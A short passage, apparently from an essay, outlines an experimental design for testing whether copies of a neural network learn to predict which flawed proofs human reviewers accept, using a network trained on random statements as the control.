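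The experimenter can't vary knowledge of people in general with a coin toss, so she would need a different measure for it. She could collect flawed proofs, record which ones human reviewers accept, and count how many examples a copy needs to predict their verdicts. The original network, trained only on random statements, would be the control. If the copies learned no faster than the original, that would be evidence that they had learned little about human error from the designers' choices. She would have to repeat the test with larger networks, since a more capable system might learn more from the same 500 statements.
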